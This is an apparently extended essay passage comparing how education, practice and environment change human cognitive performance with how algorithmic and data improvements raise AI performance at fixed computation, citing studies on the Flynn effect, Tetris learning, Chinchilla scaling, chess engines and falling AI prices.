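Lessons add very little to the energy a pupil's brain uses. A hard task typically adds 0.85 watts, so six hours of concentration on each of 180 school days would take about 790 extra kilocalories over the year, less than half a day's food.

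Schooling could still increase the brain's energy use if it added tissue. Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, looked for added tissue using a 1972 British law that raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. They compared MRI scans, taken decades after school, of people born just before and just after the cutoff date. The extra schooling had no detectable effect on brain volume, the area or thickness of the cortex, or the condition of the white matter. They also found no effect in dozens of smaller regions.

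This fits the idea that schooling mostly changes software, but the test was less sensitive than you might expect from thousands of scans. Most pupils already stayed past 15, so the law changed the schooling of only about 10% of the people in the sample. If the extra year had enlarged their brains by 2%, the average for everyone born after the cutoff would have risen by only 0.2%, which is too little to detect reliably. Judd and Kievit can rule out a large change in brain tissue, but not a modest one. Their scans also didn't measure fuel use.

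### Whether school raises *g*

IQ scores can rise without a rise in general intelligence (*g*). If schooling raises *g*, it should raise every test score in proportion to how strongly that test reflects *g*. Only some scores should rise if schooling teaches particular skills instead.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, compared these possibilities in 1,091 Scots who took ten tests at about age 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11. The best-fitting model linked schooling directly to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story, and had no link from schooling to *g*. The three tests it didn't link to schooling all involved holding a sequence in mind, such as repeating digits backwards. An earlier analysis of the same people found that schooling had no significant relation to reaction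 time, or to how quickly they took in a briefly shown image.

The evidence that schooling improves particular skills rather than *g* is fairly good but not conclusive. Models that included a link to *g* also fitted the data well, and in one check the best model was only slightly better than one that linked schooling to both *g* and particular skills. The Scots had also chosen how long to study, so the results could partly reflect other differences between them. The larger meta-analysis can't resolve the question, because most of its studies used separate tests and didn't measure *g*.

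Schooling may not change *g*, and a defender of the energy view could argue that *g* is the part of intelligence that needs energy. But someone who learns statistics can reach correct conclusions that they would have missed before, even if their digit span stays the same. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge can also help with reasoning and memory by giving people better strategies.

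### The Flynn effect

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade over the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test, so the rise shows only when people score lower on a new version than on an old one, or when later generations do better on the same version.

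Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g*, studied 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999. Children born a decade later scored about three points higher on the same version of an IQ test, and each new version lowered scores by between 3.5 and 6 points, depending on age.

A rise of three points a decade adds up to 30 over a century. By today's standards, the average person of a hundred years ago would score about 70, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Most people then weren't disabled, so the rise can't be a gain of 30 points in everything we mean by intelligence. The gains were also uneven. In the Louisville data, scores for quickly matching symbols to a code rose by about five points a decade, and scores for general knowledge by about two. Gains on eight of the eleven subtests differed from what a rise in *g* alone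 would predict.

Some psychologists call such gains "hollow" because they don't follow *g* exactly. Giangrande and colleagues disagree, arguing that *g* is a statistical summary of test scores and not intelligence itself. They point out that the harm from a brain injury doesn't follow *g* exactly either, and nobody calls that harm unimportant.

The rise was too fast for genetic change to explain. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, list better nutrition around birth, medical care and schooling among the most common explanations. Others include smaller families, less lead in the blood and more practice at taking tests. If the average person had five more years of school at the end of the century than at the start, a gain of two points per year of school would explain about a third of the 30-point rise.

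Bigger brains can't explain much of the rise in scores. By the earlier estimate, a brain one standard deviation larger adds 3.6 points, so a gain of 30 points from size alone would have required brains about 75% larger. Better nutrition may have enlarged brains slightly, but not by nearly that much. Nearly all of the rise must have happened while brains used roughly the same power, although healthier tissue could still account for some of it.

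### Why scores have fallen in some countries

The rise in intelligence test scores has slowed or reversed in several places. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found declines in seven European countries. Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the mid-1990s, when their arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, some researchers blame calculators and the test's outdated words, while a recent analysis attributes the changes more to the test itself and to people specialising in different skills.

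*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that secondary school students got worse at reasoning about shapes, and the decline remained after researchers checked that the test still measured the same thing. But in France, an apparent fall between 1999 and 2009 disappeared when researchers allowed for questions that worked differently for later test-takers. Andrzejewski and colleagues found gains on every part of an Austrian test between 2005 and 2018, though their earliest sample didn't match the population in age and sex.

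Because the trends conflict, one cause is unlikely to explain them all. But they show that average performance can rise or fall within a generation, which is far too quick for the brain's design to have changed.

### Iodine

Some environmental gains come from better brain hardware. The thyroid needs iodine to make hormones that control how a baby's brain grows, including how neurons multiply, move into place and acquire their insulation. A severe shortage during pregnancy can leave a child with a permanent intellectual disability. Adding iodine to salt prevents this damage, which good teaching later can't undo.

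An adult needs only about 150 micrograms of iodine a day, and it supplies no energy. In someone who lacks iodine, a tiny change in diet can therefore make a large difference to intelligence. But a child who gets enough iodine may grow more working tissue, which needs fuel for life, so a gain from the environment may still raise energy use. Extra iodine also can't make a genius of someone who already gets enough, because it only corrects a deficiency.

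### Practising Tetris

The most direct evidence that practice can reduce the brain's energy use comes from a study of Tetris players, *Regional glucose metabolic changes after learning a complex visuospatial/motor task* (Haier, Siegel and colleagues, 1992). The researchers used FDG-PET to measure glucose use in the brains of eight young men as they played the video game, in which players turn falling shapes and fit them together. After four to eight weeks of daily practice, the men performed more than seven times as well, yet a second scan showed that their cortex used less glucose. Those who improved most had the largest drops in glucose use in several brain areas.

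At the same power, a sevenfold improvement means that each point takes a seventh of the energy. Haier's neural efficiency hypothesis predicts this, but here the same brains are compared before and after learning, so differences in size or genes can't explain the drop.

The sample was very small, though, and the players may have been less nervous in the scanner the second time, as well as more practised. *The virtual brain* mentions 16 control participants, but they watched images passively, so they can't show what would have happened to Tetris players scanned a second time without practising. The same review also casts doubt on greater skill as the explanation for the fall in glucose use across the whole brain, since the game mainly trains people to rotate shapes in their heads.

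Later experiments had proper control groups but didn't clearly repeat the result. In *MRI assessment of cortical thickness and functional activity changes in adolescent girls*, Haier, Karama and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 26 girls to three months of Tetris or none. The players' cortex became thicker in two areas. Their brain activity during the game fell in several other areas, but the drop was significant only by a lenient statistical standard. The company that licenses Tetris paid for the study, and Haier was its paid consultant.

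In *Learning induces coordinated neuronal plasticity of metabolic demands and functional brain networks* (2022), Klug, Godbersen and colleagues scanned 41 people with PET and MRI at the same time. About half then practised for nearly an hour on each of 21 days. Those who practised tripled their scores on the hard level. Their brain structure showed no detectable change, so the thicker cortex reported in 2009 may have been a chance finding.

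Klug and colleagues measured how closely patterns of glucose use matched patterns of connectivity. For signals from two control regions to the visual cortex, the match became stronger at rest and weaker during hard play. They suggest that the brain stores a learned skill in connections that take energy to maintain, and then needs less control from higher brain regions when using it. If so, the energy used to maintain those connections at other times would offset some of the saving during the game. The study compared patterns of glucose use, not totals, so it can't show whether the players' brains used less energy overall.

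A Tetris score is also a poor unit of ability. In the scoring that Klug and colleagues used, clearing four lines together earns 7.5 times as many points per line as clearing them one by one, so a player can multiply a score by learning one good strategy. That is a real improvement in software, but a player whose score triples this way has not become three times as intelligent.

### Memory champions and brain training

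Practice can produce feats of memory that look superhuman. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence for the use of digit-image mnemonic in a superior memorist*, studied C.L., who held the world record for reciting π, at 67,890 digits. C.L. had learned an image for every two-digit number from 00 to 99 and joined the images into vivid stories. This turned the 67,890 digits into 33,945 images, and people remember images in a story much better than nearly meaningless digits.

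Many memory champions use the method of loci, imagining each item at a different point along a familiar route. According to *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, Martin Dresler and colleagues showed that training of this kind can reorganise large-scale brain networks. Such changes may not require brain tissue to grow. *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills elicit changes in task-related networks* reports that young adults improved at the skill they practised and their networks changed, with no visible change in brain structure. Trainee taxi drivers in London did show growth in the hippocampus, but they had spent far longer learning the city's streets.

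These mnemonic methods do little for other abilities, because an image that helps someone remember the number 47 doesn't help them follow an argument. *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory* describes children who spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images. Their short-term memory improved, but the benefit spread only slightly to other tasks.

Most commercial brain training makes people much better at the exercises, slightly better at similar ones, and hardly better at reasoning in general. The Tetris players in Klug and colleagues' experiment similarly improved on a separate test of mental rotation but not on a test of planning.

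School probably works better than practicing memory games because reading and arithmetic are useful in many other tasks. They also help people learn more, while mastering a memory game leads to little further learning.

### The Polgár sisters and von Neumann's tutors

László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, believed that the right upbringing could make any healthy child a genius, and set out to prove it with his three daughters. He and his wife Klára taught them at home and had them specialise in chess. Susan became women's world champion, Sofia became an international master, and Judit became the strongest female player in history and reached the world's top ten.

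The Polgár sisters are the best single case for upbringing, because their father announced his plan to train them before knowing how it would turn out. The three sisters would very probably not have become so good at chess without the training. But they also shared their parents' genes, and Judit became a much stronger player than her sisters despite a similar upbringing. Chess is also only one skill, and a person can be a world-class player without being exceptional at anything else.

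John von Neumann's education is weaker evidence. His wealthy family in Budapest hired private tutors, and when he was a teenager, the mathematician Gábor Szegő taught him. But Szegő came because von Neumann was already exceptional, so his talent was partly why he got the tutoring. His two younger brothers grew up in the same home, and neither became a great mathematician.

Biographies make tutoring look more powerful than it is, because biographers rarely write about tutored children who grew up to be ordinary. In an invented example, 5% of children receive intensive private tutoring, which raises their chance of becoming a great scientist from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. About a third of great scientists would then have been tutored, a pattern that would strike anyone reading their biographies. Yet 999 out of every 1,000 tutored children would not have become great scientists, so tutoring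 can greatly improve a child's chances without reliably producing genius.

### What twins and adopted children show

Twin studies estimate how much of the difference between people comes from the homes they grew up in. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genetic differences between people. Both kinds of twins share a home. If *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins' scores and *r*ᶠ the correlation between fraternal twins' scores, the simplest method gives

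$$\text{genes} = 2(r_i - r_f), \qquad \text{shared home} = 2r_f - r_i.$$

If the correlation in IQ is 0.8 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins, which are realistic round numbers, genes account for 60% of the variation in IQ and the shared home for 20%. The other 20% comes from experiences that twins don't share and from errors in the tests. This calculation assumes that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect intelligence.

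If the shared home accounts for 20% of the variation in IQ, differences between homes have a standard deviation of √0.20 × 15 ≈ 6.7 points, so a home two standard deviations better than average would add about 13 points. Adoption studies suggest that much of this advantage fades. Unrelated children who grow up together have somewhat similar scores when young, but their scores are hardly similar as adults. If the shared home accounts for only 5% of the variation in adults, the same excellent home would add about 7 points.

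Children adopted from deprived homes into better-off ones tend to score higher than siblings who stayed behind. This is consistent with the twin studies, because a whole group can gain several points while genes still explain most of the differences within it. The Flynn effect is an extreme example, since average scores rose greatly in populations where intelligence was highly heritable.

Twin and adoption studies also measure only the effects of the kinds of homes their participants grew up in. Very few of those families raised children as the Polgárs did, so an unusual upbringing could have a much larger effect than the ones measured in these studies. Testing this would require randomly assigning many children to years of intensive tuition and following them into adulthood, which nobody has done. No known method reliably turns ordinary children into geniuses.

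### How hard ideas become coursework

Teaching is much better at passing on what geniuses discovered. William Benzon, in *A Tale of Two Geniuses* (2013), points out that advanced students can now handle ideas that once strained von Neumann and the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman made some of them easier by inventing diagrams that show particle interactions as simple drawings. These helped physicists picture the interactions and simplified the calculations.

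Benzon suggests that computer programming also helps. Von Neumann and Feynman were brilliant at mental arithmetic, which may have trained them to think in terms of procedures and models. A student can get the same training from writing programs, without memorising hundreds of calculating tricks. Benzon calls this a "Mere Speculation", and no experiment supports it. The broader observation doesn't depend on this speculation, because university courses now teach these ideas to thousands of students whose brains are no different from their grandparents'.

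Learning an idea is much easier than discovering it, so students who can use Feynman's diagrams aren't Feynman's equals. Learning also takes much less energy. Suppose 100 physicists work 2,000 hours a year for 20 years to develop a theory, and a student later masters it in 300 hours. At 17 watts each, the physicists' brains use 68,000 kilowatt-hours during that work, and the student's brain uses about five. The student's brain still runs on 17 watts afterward, but the student can now solve problems that nobody could solve before the theory existed.

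## How much better software and data improve AI on the same computation

The same chips can run many different AI programs, and researchers can count or estimate how many operations each program takes. If a newer program does better with the same number of operations, the improvement must come from its software or its training data. Nobody can run a similar test on people, because the same brain can't have two different upbringings.

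Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, and is comparable to the energy a brain uses to grow and learn. Inference compute is the number needed to run the trained model, and corresponds to the adult brain's 17 watts.

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than thirty years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network at the same size and cut its error rate by 60% using modern training methods.

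Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, apart from better chips. If a program from 2026 gets the same test score as one from 2024 with a tenth of the operations, two years of algorithmic progress have cut the computation needed by a factor of ten. Despite the name, the reduction may come from better training data as well as better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual measure of algorithmic progress to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra inputs don't explain. Gains from any input that researchers leave out are therefore counted as algorithmic progress.

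### Gopher and Chinchilla

Google's AI lab DeepMind trained two language models that illustrate this. One of them, Gopher, has 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, roughly as the strengths of synapses do in a brain. It learned by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 300 billion tokens of text.

Developers at the time mostly spent bigger budgets on bigger models. The standard advice was that a lab with ten times as much computation should make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 400 models, and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4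 trillion tokens of text.

Each parameter takes about two operations per token when a model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. So

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens},$$

$$\text{Gopher: } 6 \times (280 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 5.0 \times 10^{23},$$

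$$\text{Chinchilla: } 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}.$$

The formula is only approximate, and Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two training budgets as the same, at about 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Running Chinchilla also takes a quarter as much computation. At two operations per parameter, it uses about 140 billion operations for each token, compared with about 560 billion for Gopher.

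Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a model's average prediction error, *L*, explains why the smaller model won:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. *E* is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little training text. With the fitted constants, Gopher's limited size adds only about 0.05 to its error, while its limited training text adds 0.25. For Chinchilla the two numbers are about 0.08 and 0.16, a lower total.

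Chinchilla saves 420 billion operations on every token, so after processing about 1.4 trillion tokens it has saved as many operations as its whole training took. Many developers now go further and train small models on much more text than would give the lowest error for the training budget, because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the resulting models take little computation to run. Training on more text, like extra years of teaching, increases only the resources used to build a mind.

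### Estimating the rate of progress

Chinchilla is one improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of all improvements together by adding dates to the same kind of formula. They assumed that better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more training text than it has, and that both advantages grow by a steady percentage each year. They then fitted these growth rates to the errors that 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 made on standard collections of text.

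If the number of parameters needed for a given error halves every *T*ₙ months, and the amount of text halves every *T*ᵈ months, the computation halves every *T* months, where

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{T_n} + \frac{1}{T_d}.$$

For example, if the number of parameters needed halves every 24 months and the amount of text halves every 12, then after two years a developer needs half the parameters and a quarter of the text. That takes an eighth of the computation, so the computation needed halves every 8 months.

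Ho and colleagues estimated a rate close to the one in this invented example, with the computation needed halving every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or falling about 2.7-fold a year. A good part of the total came from the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They estimate that it cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate, though the range is wide, from 3-fold to 46-fold.

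Compounding the yearly rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving in computation of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn against taking that number literally, since they saw no gain even half as large between any two models in their data. They also can't tell from their method whether a model needed less text because its algorithm learned more from each sentence or because someone had chosen better sentences.

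### Newer estimates

Later estimates are mostly higher, but they don't all measure the same thing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale of ability, so researchers can compare models across many years. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho for the research group Epoch AI, the paper's main method gives a gain of about 6-fold a year, and two alternative methods give 10-fold and 20-fold.

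*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method. It takes a fixed level of ability, finds the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and draws a line through them. The estimated compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year in 2023–2025. MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress because it tracks how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought figures of around 16 to 26 were reasonable for the fall in compute needed to reach a benchmark score but overstated real progress. The commenter also thought Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate was too low.

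Estimating the rate of progress from only a few models can give badly wrong results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The gap arose because the two companies had different software at the same time. Treating it as one month of progress would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

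That is also a problem for the more elaborate models, which usually assume that all developers have equally good software on any given date. Ho acknowledges that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate in one of his papers as much as nine times slower. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, avoid the assumption by estimating a separate efficiency for each major developer. In 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they found that improvements shared by the whole field reduced the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods they compared. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 or 20 months apart, so the reduction was roughly 3.5-fold a year. On a test of difficult maths problems, the shared gain between the two periods was 11-fold.

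| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for the same performance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | About 3.5-fold | Not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catch-up progress in 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Depends on the method |

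An estimate of several-fold a year for the gain from better software and data seems safe, but a more precise one doesn't. Developers also tune models for well-known tests, which can make progress on other tasks look faster than it is.

Mertens and colleagues compared models trained by the same company at about the same time. They found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much computation to match one at the 90th percentile. Two systems with the same training compute can therefore differ enormously, which matters for the argument about von Neumann. Part of this gap is probably due to specialisation, since a model tuned for programming may do badly on a general exam, just as two equally able people may do very differently on a law exam.

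AI software that needs only a third as much computation a year later must have been wasteful to begin with, and people have been training large neural networks for only a few years. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the brain's learning rules, so a brain may have much less waste to remove. The AI figures show that better software can replace a great deal of computation, but they don't show how much a brain could still save.

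### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess gives an independent check, because its rules haven't changed and a rating measures how well a program plays. On the Elo rating scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points against them.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2850. It used 30 processors and 480 chips designed for chess. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post from 2020, estimated how well a much later program, Stockfish 8, would have played on ordinary 1990s computers. The post limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, ran thousands of games against slower versions of itself and other programs, and then matched those limits to the speeds of old processors. By this estimate, Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994.

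*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* revised the result a year later, using more direct measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on old machines. In the revised estimate, Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1997. Other programs for home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006, on machines from that year, so the better software was worth about a decade of better hardware.

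| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Stockfish 8 passes Kasparov's rating somewhere between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move, so it can play at his level with less than 1% of the computation in the top row. Halving the number of positions lowers its rating by only 14 points at the top of the table but by 335 at the bottom, so a program that already has plenty of computation gains little from more. Clever methods can't make up for having very little computation.

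The dates are approximate. The author thinks matching old processors to years could be wrong by a factor of a few, and the experiment gave Stockfish more memory than computers had in the 1990s. But adapting Stockfish to such slow machines, which nobody had done, would probably have made it better. Programs based on neural networks did worse on old hardware. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000.

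Programmers in 1997 might not have been able to write Stockfish 8. Its developers test changes by having the program play thousands of fast games, which takes a lot of computation. A program that needs little computation to run may still have needed a lot to develop.

Ho and colleagues describe an experiment similar to the chess one, using programs that check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Over those twenty years, better software had helped about as much as better hardware.

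### What falling prices mean

The most recent figures are for prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games. On average, the cost fell 47% every quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on maths problems and 7- to 10-fold on games.

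In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question, a more than 700-fold drop. Such large drops tend to come soon after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

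A higher price per token doesn't always make a task more expensive. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-6 Astra matched the overall score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. On coding tasks, it matched Fable 5.1 at about 60% of the cost, mainly because it used fewer tokens than any other system in the comparison.

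But a model that costs 40% as much doesn't necessarily use 40% of the computation or energy. The price of a task depends on three things:

$$\text{price} = \text{operations} \times \text{cost per operation} \times \text{markup}.$$

A price can fall because the model needs fewer operations, chips have become cheaper, or competition has reduced the seller's profit. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies may also be selling below cost, with investors paying the difference.

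Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *The Price of Progress* (2025), using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for the money, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To reduce the effect of profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so sellers can't charge much more than the computing costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives as about 1.3-fold a year. This left a roughly threefold annual fall in the computation needed to run a model at a given level.

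The threefold fall in computation is the figure to compare with brains, because cheaper hardware and lower profit margins have no equivalent in a brain. It accounts for less than half of the 13-fold fall in prices on a logarithmic scale (log 3 / log 13 ≈ 0.43). This share is a rough estimate because the two studies cover different periods and tests.

Energy is different again:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per joule}}.$$

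Cutting a program's operations to a third cuts its energy use to about a third only if the average energy per operation stays the same. It may not, because moving numbers around a chip can take much more energy than calculating with them. For instance, many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the computer still has to keep the whole network in memory and fetch the parts it needs.

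Direct measurements of energy show slower improvement. Gundlach and colleagues cite an experiment that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with the hardware held constant. That is about 1.8-fold a year, far less than 13 but still remarkable. If a brain's software improved that fast, the same 17 watts would do more than three times as much after two years.

We can also hold power roughly constant by tracking what a single machine can do. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the best models of any size by a year or less. Such a card typically uses a few hundred watts, far more than a brain but far less than a data centre. Its owner can get a much more capable model every year by downloading new software.

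### What better data contributes

Ho's own best guess of a 10-fold improvement each year implies that DeepSeek-V3 gets about a million times as much from each operation as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, in 2019. That is odd, because the two networks have fairly similar designs. To explain this, Ho suggests in the Epoch AI article that most of the gain came from better training data, and that some improvements save far more computation in large models than in small ones.

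GPT-2 and its contemporaries learned from loosely filtered web pages. Developers now remove duplicates and junk, choose the mix of subjects, and add text that other models have written to teach particular skills. This works like increasing *D* in the error formula above, because one clear explanation can teach a model as much as many muddled pages. Companies clearly think better data is worth paying for. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

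A comparison of developers by Mertens and colleagues fits this explanation. They estimate that Microsoft's models got about 60 times as much from their computation as small developers' models did, while DeepSeek's got only 2.3 times as much. Microsoft makes the Phi models, which are small and learn largely from artificial text written in the style of textbooks. This evidence is indirect, because the estimate covers everything Microsoft does differently, not just its data. Textbook-style text may also help more with exam questions than with other kinds of work.

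Comparing models trained with the same amount of computation gives the clearest evidence of how much data and methods together can improve AI. Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, did much better on MMLU than GPT-3 from 2020, although training each took about the same amount of computation. The newer model has about a ninth as many parameters. Ho calculates that this amounts to algorithmic progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

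### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". This can work better than learning from ordinary text, which shows only which word came next, because the teacher can give a probability for every possible next word. The student therefore also learns which other words would have been nearly as good.

The best-known early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took about 3% of the computation used to train BERT, a saving of about 33-fold. That figure leaves out the computation used to train the original BERT model, which DistilBERT was trained to imitate.

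Once one company has trained an excellent large model, others can use its answers to train smaller ones. This method, called distillation, probably explains part of why good models become cheap so fast, though recent measurements rarely separate its effect from that of other methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. They suggest that distillation and mixtures of experts may have helped more in the highest range.

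Like the physics student described earlier, the student model can learn with less computation because it doesn't have to rediscover what its teacher knows.

### Practising on problems with answers that can be checked

Copying text teaches a model to write what people have already written. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries to solve problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check a result or run the code. This kind of training produced the first "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of steps before answering.

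Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) uses the relationship between the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and their training compute to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across three tests of science and maths, gains were typically around tenfold, though the plausible range for some models ran from no gain to a hundredfold. The extra training in reasoning probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

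But reasoning models also write much more, and every extra token takes computation. To separate the effect of practice from that of longer reasoning, Ho and Berg compared versions of Anthropic's Claude with and without long reasoning. They found that the two contributed about equally, so in a tenfold gain, each accounted for a factor of roughly three (√10 ≈ 3.2).

The early reasoning models saved a lot of computation in training, but used more for each answer than a larger model would have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor even without long reasoning, and long reasoning multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a larger model trained with ten times the computation would have had about 3.2 times as many parameters and used about 3.2 times as much computation per token.

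Reasoning models have become much cheaper to run, as the prices for GPQA Diamond show. Reasoning may also have sped up AI progress overall. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, on a scale that combines many tests. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The faster improvement doesn't measure the gain from a fixed amount of computation, because companies were also spending more on computing.

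Reinforcement learning on maths and code seems to help with a fairly wide range of other work. Only about 10% of the tests Ho and Berg looked at showed essentially no improvement. The gains were smallest on tasks such as writing fiction and working out where someone took a photograph. These results may overstate how widely the training helps, however, because most AI tests consist of questions with clear right answers, the kind these models have practised most.

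## Where AI gains still depended on more computation

AI software improved while companies were also buying far more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If new methods help mainly when used with a lot of computation, better software can't simply replace hardware.

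### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold saving in computation that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012–2023. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. These components included the method for tracking word order and the rule for updating the network's parameters. Most of the changes saved less than twofold. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch to the transformer itself, gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

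To see what happens as models grow, Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. The LSTM was a common design for text before transformers. It reads one token at a time and compresses what it has read into a running summary, whereas a transformer can access any earlier token directly. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one.

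The saving grows because the two designs improve at different rates. Suppose an LSTM's avoidable error falls in proportion to 1/*C*ᵃ, where *C* is training compute, and a transformer's falls faster, in proportion to 1/*C*ᵇ. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$\text{saving from the transformer} \propto C^{\,1 - a/b}.$$

If *a* were 0.06 and *b* 0.08 (invented numbers), the exponent would be one quarter, so a budget 10,000 times larger would make the saving ten times larger.

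Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the results look like this:

| Change | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold |
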